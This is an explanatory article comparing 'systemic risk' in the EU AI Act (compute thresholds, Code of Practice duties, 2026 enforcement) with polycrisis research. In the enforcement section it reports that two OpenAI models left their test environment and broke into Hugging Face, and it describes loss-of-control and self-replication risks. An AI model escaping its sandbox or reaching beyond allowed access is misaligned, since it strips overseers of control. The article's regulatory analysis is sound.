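# "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act and in polycrisis scholarship

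## How did "systemic risk" come to have two meanings?

People who write about artificial intelligence use the term "systemic risk" in two ways. The legal sense, from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, with wide effects in the EU. The risk-studies sense is the chance that a disruption spreads through a connected system, and perhaps into others, until the whole system fails.

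Both meanings of "systemic risk" go back to banking. The EU AI Act uses the term for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties under the Act because of systemic risk. By the time of the Act, scholars of risk had spent some twenty years applying the term to epidemics, floods and failing infrastructure.

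### Banking

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause another's. Suppose Bank B has lent 50 million euros to Bank A and has 40 million euros of capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. If A fails and repays nothing, B loses more than its capital and becomes insolvent. B then defaults on what it owes Bank C, and C also fails if its loss exceeds its capital. This is a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes the next, within a system or across systems. With 60 million euros of capital, B would have been weakened but still solvent, and the cascade would have stopped.

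Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, describe this sequence but don't give the figures. They quote a governor of the Bank of England who compared banks to mountaineers tied to one rope. In what became one of the most cited definitions, they use the term for the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system" and not just in single parts of it, and say the evidence for such a risk is that most or all of the parts move together.

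Parts of a system can also fail together without causing each other's failure, and Kaufman and Scott found three meanings of "systemic risk" in use. Some writers meant a large shock that hits most of the economy at once. Others meant the chain reaction from A to B to C. A third group meant that when one bank fails, investors look for banks with similar holdings and withdraw money from sound and unsound ones alike until they can tell them apart. The withdrawals force banks to sell assets quickly, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices weaken the banks and frighten investors further. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens (or, in other cases, weakens) its own cause.

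Kaufman and Scott doubted that chain reactions often brought down healthy banks. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. Congressional staff calculated that if those banks had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the estimated loss, only 27 of them would have become insolvent. In a simulation of American interbank lending in early 1998, the failure of the largest borrower, with a loss rate of 40 percent, caused between two and six other banks to fail. Together, those banks held less than 1 percent of bank assets. This evidence concerns direct loans between American banks. Kaufman and Scott thought that panics over similar holdings were more frequent than chain reactions, and they wrote five years before the 2008 crisis.

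Two accounts co-written by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, give different origins for the term "systemic risk". *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) traces it to debates about global finance after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s. *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025) traces it to mathematical models of the 1950s, which researchers used to study the spread of viruses and the breakdown of ecosystems. The term's route into policy is clearer. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) follows it from the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, through a 1998 EU directive on the settlement of payments and securities, to the laws that came after 2008.

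The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) is the most important of those laws for the later history. It established the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole while other authorities supervise individual firms. The regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, the part of the economy outside finance. In 2019 the EU reworded the definition to include harm to the real economy of a single member state.

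This definition has two parts, a disruption inside a system and damage beyond it. It does not single out any type of firm, because any intermediary, market or piece of infrastructure may matter to the system to some degree. The regulation's preamble takes three criteria from international regulators for judging how much an institution matters: its size, and two that depend on what surrounds it, namely how easily others could replace it and its links with the rest of the system.

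In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the Stanford economist John Taylor found the term as "vague and amorphous" as it had been when Kaufman and Scott wrote, and doubted that regulators could use it to identify important firms in advance. Renn and colleagues raise a similar objection to a nearly identical definition by the International Monetary Fund and two other bodies. They ask how anyone can know beforehand which events could cause serious harm, and where the financial system ends.

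### Risk studies

By then the term was already in use outside finance. In 2003 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*, the results of a project on large-scale disasters, when the September 11 attacks, mad cow disease and the Canadian ice storms were still recent. The report deals with risks to "the systems on which society depends", among them health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. It gives a car accident as a contrasting example, because an accident harms individuals but has only an isolated impact on society. The report covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety. It expressly excludes systemic risks to financial markets, although, as Renn and colleagues note, specialists in those markets had developed the concept.

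The wider scope brought an interest in connections of every kind. The OECD observed that networks of transport, trade and information help rescuers learn what has happened and reach victims, but also multiply the channels through which harm can spread. Whereas a cascade of bank failures spreads through loans, the OECD's version of systemic risk included harm that could spread as a pathogen, a pollutant or a technical fault.

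Renn and colleagues think that neither definition from 2003 works. The OECD did not say how large an impact must be, or how heavily a society must depend on a system, before a risk is systemic. Kaufman and Scott's wording fits almost anything. The death of an animal, the bankruptcy of one firm and the lighting of a match all qualify, because each is a breakdown of an entire system in which most of the parts fail together. The second criticism is a little unfair, because Kaufman and Scott were writing about banks, but it matters once other fields borrow their definition.

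Renn's own approach was to describe systemic risks by their properties. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, name four:

- **Complexity.** So many causes interact that researchers struggle to link a particular harm to a particular cause, or to measure the link.
- **Uncertainty.** Even good science cannot predict with precision which events will occur or what will follow from them.
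- **Ambiguity.** People who accept the same findings can still disagree about what they mean.
- **Ripple effects.** The harm has secondary and tertiary consequences in fields far from its source.

These explanations follow *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal study that applies Renn's scheme to the AI Act. The Covid-19 pandemic is a clear example of ripple effects because it began as a health crisis, then caused economic downturns and strained relations between states. Klinke and Renn argue that risks with these properties overstretch established risk management, which works best when an insurer or agency can estimate the damage and probability of one hazard at a time.

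The list has since changed. By 2017 Renn and colleagues were describing systemic risks as global, highly interconnected, non-linear (a small cause can have a disproportionate effect, sometimes past an unknown tipping point) and stochastic (more than one future is possible). Ambiguity was no longer on the main list. It describes disagreement between people, whereas the newer properties mostly describe how a system behaves, so the change brought the concept closer to the science of complex systems.

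The 2018 guidelines of the International Risk Governance Council, an advisory body, characterise systemic risks by their cascading effects on "the larger system", as Liu and Renn report. Hacker and colleagues add that the guidelines favour preparing for shocks and adapting repeatedly over relying on prediction alone. A more recent research agenda, *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, expands the classic opening question of risk analysis, "What can go wrong?", to cover failures caused by cascades across interdependent systems. Scholars of polycrisis, meaning crises in several systems that are causally entangled, draw on the same ideas.

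### Platform law

EU lawmakers used the term differently in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to companies that run platforms or search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, take measures against those risks and undergo outside audits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them.

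The DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. Hacker and colleagues summarise the list in four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse and elections; and harm to minors and to public well-being. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads the list as open-ended, so that companies and the Commission may identify further risks case by case. Critics have asked whether "systemic" refers to the whole platform, its recommendation algorithm, its advertising system or the digital world around it.

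A study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023 measured systemic risk by severity and reach. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how the researchers judged the danger of a piece of content in its context and weighed it against the size of the audience or the intensity of its exposure. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needed to reach a systemic level. This measure does not require one failure to cause another, as a bank cascade does. It keeps one part of the financial definition, damage to society, but puts less weight on the other, disruption inside a system.

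### The AI Act negotiations

"Systemic risk" was not part of the AI Act's original scheme. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it sorted AI by use. It wanted to ban a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones and require transparency for some others. High-risk uses included safety components of products and systems for sensitive fields such as the administration of justice. The Commission expected them to make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. It placed responsibility mainly on the company that supplied the finished system. According to Kutterer, the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for tasks such as sorting images, and it asked their makers only to cooperate with the firms that used them.

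Kutterer describes how that plan failed in the Council, where member state governments negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly left general-purpose AI out of the law. In 2022 the French presidency drafted a separate title for it, which extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems in high-risk settings. Under the Czech presidency the governments kept that idea but left the details to later legislation, because they increasingly disagreed about what the duties should be. They also let developers avoid regulation by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

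The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the week before, and by January it had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so it had time to react. Its position of June 2023 put duties on the developers of "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have to identify and reduce the foreseeable harm from their models to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democratic institutions and the legal order. But Parliament placed these duties among the rules for high-risk uses, which in Kutterer's view led to inconsistencies.

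The "high-risk" category was hard to apply across the value chain, the sequence of firms and products through which a model passes from its developer to its users. One company may train a model that a second builds into recruitment software for employers and a third builds into a study aid for students. "High-risk" can describe the recruitment software, but it does not fit the model, which has no single use. A law that regulates only uses places the burden on firms that did not train the model and may know little about it. Kutterer writes that systemic risks are by their nature not confined to one use or application. Creating a separate class for these risks allowed lawmakers to regulate the developer directly and leave the high-risk rules in place for finished systems.

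Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk in the deal of 8 December 2023, after a dispute that Kutterer counts among the most heavily lobbied of the talks. The main criterion, the amount of computation used in training, was also added late in the talks, and negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before choosing 10^25. The structure follows a recent precedent, the Digital Services Act (DSA), with basic duties for all providers and heavier ones for a few. Very large platforms had faced their first deadline for systemic-risk assessments under the DSA only that August.

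It is harder to establish why the negotiators chose this word. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft of 7 December because no official text was public yet, suggests that time pressure, the resemblance to the DSA and the year's arguments about existential risk "likely played a role". Some researchers and leading AI companies were warning of catastrophe from future systems, while other researchers wanted attention for harms already under way. The agreed preamble covered both concerns, mentioning weapons development and models that replicate themselves as well as false and discriminatory content.

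The DSA tests for size, but the AI Act considers a model's capability as well as its reach. Palumbo points out that a model can therefore fall into the systemic-risk class even if its developer has few customers. The AI Act's meaning of systemic risk differs even more from the one used in finance. Financial systemic risk comes from dependencies inside the system, as Carey explains, whereas many of the risks covered by the AI Act arise from a model's interaction with society, such as the erosion of democratic processes.

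The Act's definition keeps part of the idea of a cascade, since it requires that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain. But the risk spreads from a model to the products that contain it, and one product's failure doesn't have to cause another's. A flaw in a popular model would appear in all of those products at about the same time, which is closer to Kaufman and Scott's banks with similar holdings than to their falling dominoes.

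## When does EU law say that an AI model carries systemic risk?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and Articles 51 and 52 determine which general-purpose models are classified as models "with systemic risk". The classification depends mostly on how much computation the developer used in training, so a model can be classified this way before anyone has shown that it poses the danger described in Article 3(65).

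### The definition

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Even a serious risk is not systemic under the Act unless it meets all three conditions.

The spread requirement is probably the easiest to meet, since other firms build their products on general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues call this "vertical" diffusion, as opposed to the "horizontal" spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses.

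A model can have an impact on the market through its reach, or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues worry that if "market" covers only economic effects, large-scale discrimination might not count, because its effect on markets is indirect. The Act's legal basis, a treaty article on harmonising the internal market, gives this narrow reading some support. They prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of what makes the EU market a regulated space. The definition supports this reading by listing harm to fundamental rights as a source of market impact, but they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

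The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The words "specific to" are the hardest to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read them.

"Risk" could mean a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Older models also pose risks in these categories, so under this reading hardly any category would be specific to the most advanced models, and the law would cover very little.

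Alternatively, the level of risk must be specific. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose an older model is slightly more helpful than a search engine to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and a new model is far more helpful. The category of risk is the same, but the new model raises the level, so the risk counts as systemic. If both models discriminate against women equally often when they sort job applications, the level of that risk is the same for both, so it is not systemic even if the harm is large.

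On the broadest reading, the risk need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text is one such capability, so discrimination and false statements at scale could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110 in the preamble, which describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. The generous reading fits badly with Article 51, which identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute. Those tests would not make sense for a capability as ordinary as writing text.

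Hacker and colleagues also think lawmakers made a conceptual mistake. As better models appear, an older one can drop out of the class even though its risks and uses have not changed. They would let any model count as carrying systemic risk and state separately which models have the extra duties. Lawmakers could still limit those duties to large models, for example to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement, without implying that other models are safe.

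### Classification

A model must first count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

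Article 51 classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The first condition relies mainly on a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

For some large language models of the "dense transformer" type, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the Commission accepts this estimate:

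C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies.

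The smaller model may still cross the threshold, since another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough. The European Commission expects the developer to add the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating any synthetic training data that is not public, including data it discarded. The developer can leave out compute for safety tests, for experiments that only taught its staff something, and for training a larger model from which it distilled this one. The Commission also allows an error of 30 percent, so a model with an estimate close to the threshold could be on either side of it. An estimate of 9 × 10^24, for example, could represent anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

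Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes they achieve 50 percent of it. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

A provider (the company that places a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate, before the main training run begins, how much they will use.

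The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The most promising argument is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, which the provider can support with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve, so a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be far less capable than the most advanced models.

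It is much harder to argue that a model is among the most advanced but safe. Hacker and colleagues think the Act leaves room for this argument. They read high-impact capabilities as necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient, so a leading model with near-perfect guardrails might not belong in the class. The European Commission rejects that example and regards safeguards as a way for providers to carry out their duties, not as a reason to exempt them. The Commission's position seems more workable, since safeguards can fail and users can sometimes remove them, but it leaves the provider of a leading model with few arguments against classification.

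The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, only one of which concerns compute. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide to the law, says the criteria include a model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it in the EU. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

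The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) assess ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, though they admit that this assessment is subjective. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, but ESM3 works with proteins and does not generate human language, so under the guidelines it probably does not count as general-purpose and falls outside the law.

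Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That looks too high, because their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the Commission's formula. The higher number more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version is below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, and the gap they describe is wider than they thought.

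### What providers must do

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse. The evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

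The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts, including Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security. Hacker and colleagues say that signing the Code brings a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the drafters wrote that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

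Before a company that has signed the Code releases a model, it goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model and writes scenarios for each.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

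In the third step, the company compares the model with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must describe capabilities the current model has not reached. For biological weapons, a tier might be the ability to guide a novice through a particular stage of production. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and people can get around safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must justify that choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

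After release, companies update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and give outside evaluators free access for testing. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental-rights law.

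Appendix 1 of the Code sets out which risks companies should look for, beginning with five types from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animal welfare. A company lists possible risks of these types and then considers the characteristics of each risk.

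Samwald and colleagues call three characteristics essential, and these are the three elements of the legal definition. Six others are "contributing" characteristics, which inform the judgement:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can compound or cascade, setting off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
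- The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A cascade is therefore relevant to whether a risk is systemic under the Code, but it is not required, and it is not enough if the risk lacks one of the essential characteristics.

Companies must always assess four specified risks, whatever other risks they identify. The first is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to such an accident. The second is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large and sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

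Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension in the negotiations over this list, about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which are more likely in the near term but whose costs are harder for companies to estimate. They call the result a compromise. Fundamental rights are among the five types, but of the entries for the four specified risks, only the one on manipulation refers to them. A company has to examine discrimination seriously only if its own analysis identifies it as a systemic risk.

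### The position in December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

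The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The requests included questions about safety, copyright and transparency. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

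The requests followed incidents over the summer. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents.

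It is less clear that the Act covers an incident of this kind. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that a model in internal testing may therefore escape the duties. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run. That helps with a model that later reaches the market, but perhaps not with one the company never intends to release.

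Staffing is another constraint. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

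The threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP, despite long-standing pressure to change it. The chairs argued in 2025 that it might soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They suggested a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption, or criteria based on capabilities. Their statement accompanies the online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

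The compute threshold may also miss models that pose serious risks. Hacker and colleagues point out that gains in efficiency and in reinforcement learning have weakened the link between training compute and capability. A small model deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more than a large one that few people use. Raising the threshold would not help with this. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks and reserving the more expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend to use in high-risk fields.

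Under Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without a new law, through a delegated act, a legal instrument that it adopts itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

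The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2026, mostly concerns other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

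Nobody outside the Commission seems to know exactly how many companies the systemic-risk rules cover. The Code's chairs drafted their chapter assuming there would be 5 to 15 such companies. The August figure of more than thirty includes providers of ordinary general-purpose models, and the Commission has not published the full list. The number of models is growing faster than the number of companies that train them, and Bertuzzi reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

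## How do polycrisis scholars explain systemic danger, and where does AI fit?

Polycrisis scholars start with the systems people depend on, such as food, energy and finance, rather than with a product such as an AI model. They study how a crisis in one system can cause or worsen crises in others. Most of their work concerns climate change, pandemics, war and economic instability, and AI is still a small part of it.

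The complexity theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, used it in 2016 to describe the EU's simultaneous troubles with finance, migration and Brexit. It became widely known in January 2023, when it was the buzzword of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos.

### Polycrisis and systemic risk

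*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems", serious enough to damage humanity's prospects. Entangled crises do different, and usually greater, harm than they would have done separately. Three of the co-authors, including Lawrence and Homer-Dixon, work at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. Ortwin Renn is also a co-author.

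Polycrisis scholars use "crisis" to mean something sudden that seriously harms many people in a short time. The Cuban Missile Crisis doesn't qualify, because the nuclear war it threatened never happened.

Lawrence and colleagues build on the risk-studies sense of systemic risk, but they see three differences between the concepts:

- Systemic risk refers to harm that might happen, and polycrisis to harm that is happening.
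- Scholars usually trace a systemic risk to one or two systems, whereas a polycrisis involves several. Two systems in crisis would technically be enough, but researchers can analyse a pair without a special concept. Larger numbers are much harder. Counting only direct effects of one system on another, two systems have 2 possible links, three have 6, and the eight global systems in the authors' scheme have 56.
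- Writers on systemic risk stress the complexity of the risks, and Lawrence and colleagues stress the complexity of the systems in which the risks develop.

The second difference is a matter of degree, because several of the definitions of systemic risk that Liu and Renn collected already include harm that crosses from one system to another.

Liu and Renn also draw the first distinction differently, basing it mainly on what researchers do. Systemic risk researchers look for the causes of possible disasters in order to prevent them, while polycrisis researchers concentrate more on handling several crises that have already begun. Liu and Renn also count crises as a polycrisis if their causes are unrelated but their impacts interact, as might happen if an earthquake and an unconnected bank failure strained the same government budget. Lawrence and colleagues exclude mere coincidences, though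 they could probably include this case if the strained budget made either crisis worse. Renn co-wrote both papers, so even the concept's main authors have not settled on one version of it.

### How a system enters crisis

Lawrence and colleagues attribute a crisis to two kinds of cause. A stress is a slow pressure that weakens a system's ability to stay stable, usually over years or decades. A trigger event is fast, lasting days or months, and combines with stresses to push the system into crisis. Their diagram joins the two with a multiplication sign because neither causes a crisis alone.

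Polycrisis scholars picture the system as a ball in a basin. Small disturbances move the ball, but it rolls back towards the bottom because feedback loops inside the system counteract change. Stresses weaken those loops, which makes the basin shallower, so a smaller push can knock the ball out. The system is in crisis from the time the ball leaves its basin until it returns or settles in another.

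In this account, the stresses behind the 2008 financial crisis were a growing worldwide trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and the major banks' large holdings of these securities, which tied their balance sheets together. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a cascade of defaults. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing large commercial banks, cutting interest rates and supplying enormous amounts of money. The economy then settled into a new state of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the Covid-19 pandemic.

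A new equilibrium can be worse than the old one. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries, but under this model they were not crises, because they were stable.

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a later report for the financial sector, argues that leaders pay too much attention to triggers. During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, some politicians blamed lightning and unattended campfires. Lightning has always started fires, but drought, a warmer climate and poor forest management made these fires far more destructive. Triggers are also mostly unpredictable, whereas researchers can track stresses over time.

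The model is easier to apply to the past than to the future. After Lehman collapsed, it was easy to see that the basin had become shallow, but it's much harder to measure a basin's depth while the ball is still inside. One sign to watch for, the 2025 report suggests, is that a weakened system needs more time and money to recover from shocks.

### How crises spread between systems

Lawrence and Homer-Dixon's group adapted three pathways between systems from an ecological study that compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems.

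In the first pathway, one stress affects two systems. For example, an ageing population increases demand for healthcare and strains the economy, because fewer people work while governments spend more on pensions and care. Either system can weaken without the other failing. If both enter crisis at about the same time, the shared stress may be the cause.

The second pathway is a domino effect, in which a crisis in one system adds to the stresses in another or triggers a crisis there. The Covid-19 pandemic deepened economic inequality, and heavy government spending in response set off inflation. Lawrence and colleagues warn against taking the domino metaphor too literally. Their map of the years around the pandemic is a branching network in which each crisis has several causes.

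In the third pathway, crises form a feedback loop. In the authors' example, economic turmoil creates grievances that help populist leaders win power. These leaders weaken the rule of law and cut economic ties with other countries, which usually makes the turmoil worse. They then blame foreigners or internal enemies for it and gain more support. The authors think this has happened in countries as different as Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka. Such a loop is hard to stop because a government may be unable to solve either problem without first solving the other.

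The evidence supports treating these pathways as a list of possibilities more than as an account of how the whole world works. The authors say that today's crises "appear" to be synchronising and that researchers know little about the mechanisms connecting them. They give examples of the populist loop but don't measure its strength, and they call some of the future outcomes on their map speculative.

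### How researchers assess the danger

Liu and Renn describe four steps in a conventional risk assessment. For a chemical plant, analysts would identify a possible leak, work out who would be exposed, estimate how much harm a given dose would do, and calculate the probability of different amounts of damage. Such an assessment can miss what happens when a flood both causes the leak and closes a local hospital.

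Assessing each system separately has a similar weakness, because networks that are resilient on their own can fail through their connections. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins cite the blackout that spread across Italy in September 2003 as an example.

One alternative is to draw a network of stresses, triggers and crises, then count the arrows into and out of each one. On the 2024 map, the pandemic is highly influential because many arrows lead out of it, and inflation is particularly vulnerable because many lead into it. The World Economic Forum has published similar diagrams since 2007, but their links show only which risks people expect to occur together, not which cause which, and they leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely. The data come from surveys of business leaders and experts. Scientists who assessed the same risks generally thought them more likely and more harmful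 than the survey respondents did.

Researchers can also monitor the stresses. The 2025 Cascade report names fourteen, gives data sources for tracking them, and judges which of nine global systems each stress affects. Industrial food production relies on a few species, intensive methods and long trade routes, and the authors think this weakens five systems, including energy and social order. They find that twelve of the fourteen stresses affect the economy and only four affect the energy system. These counts don't measure how strongly the stresses affect each system.

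Liu and Renn also recommend methods from resilience theory, which test whether a system could keep working, or recover in time, if several shocks came at once. Such tests are useful when nobody can predict the shocks. But none of these methods yields a reliable probability that a polycrisis will occur, so it is difficult to compare the danger with other risks or decide how much to spend on it.

### Objections to the concept

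Critics most often complain that "polycrisis" is a buzzword. Lawrence and colleagues largely agree that people had used it as one. One dictionary defines it as several catastrophic events at the same time, which could describe almost any bad year. Lawrence and colleagues instead require causal links between the crises. This helps, but they deliberately left the amount of harm required "somewhat ambiguous", so researchers can still disagree about whether a given set of crises qualifies.

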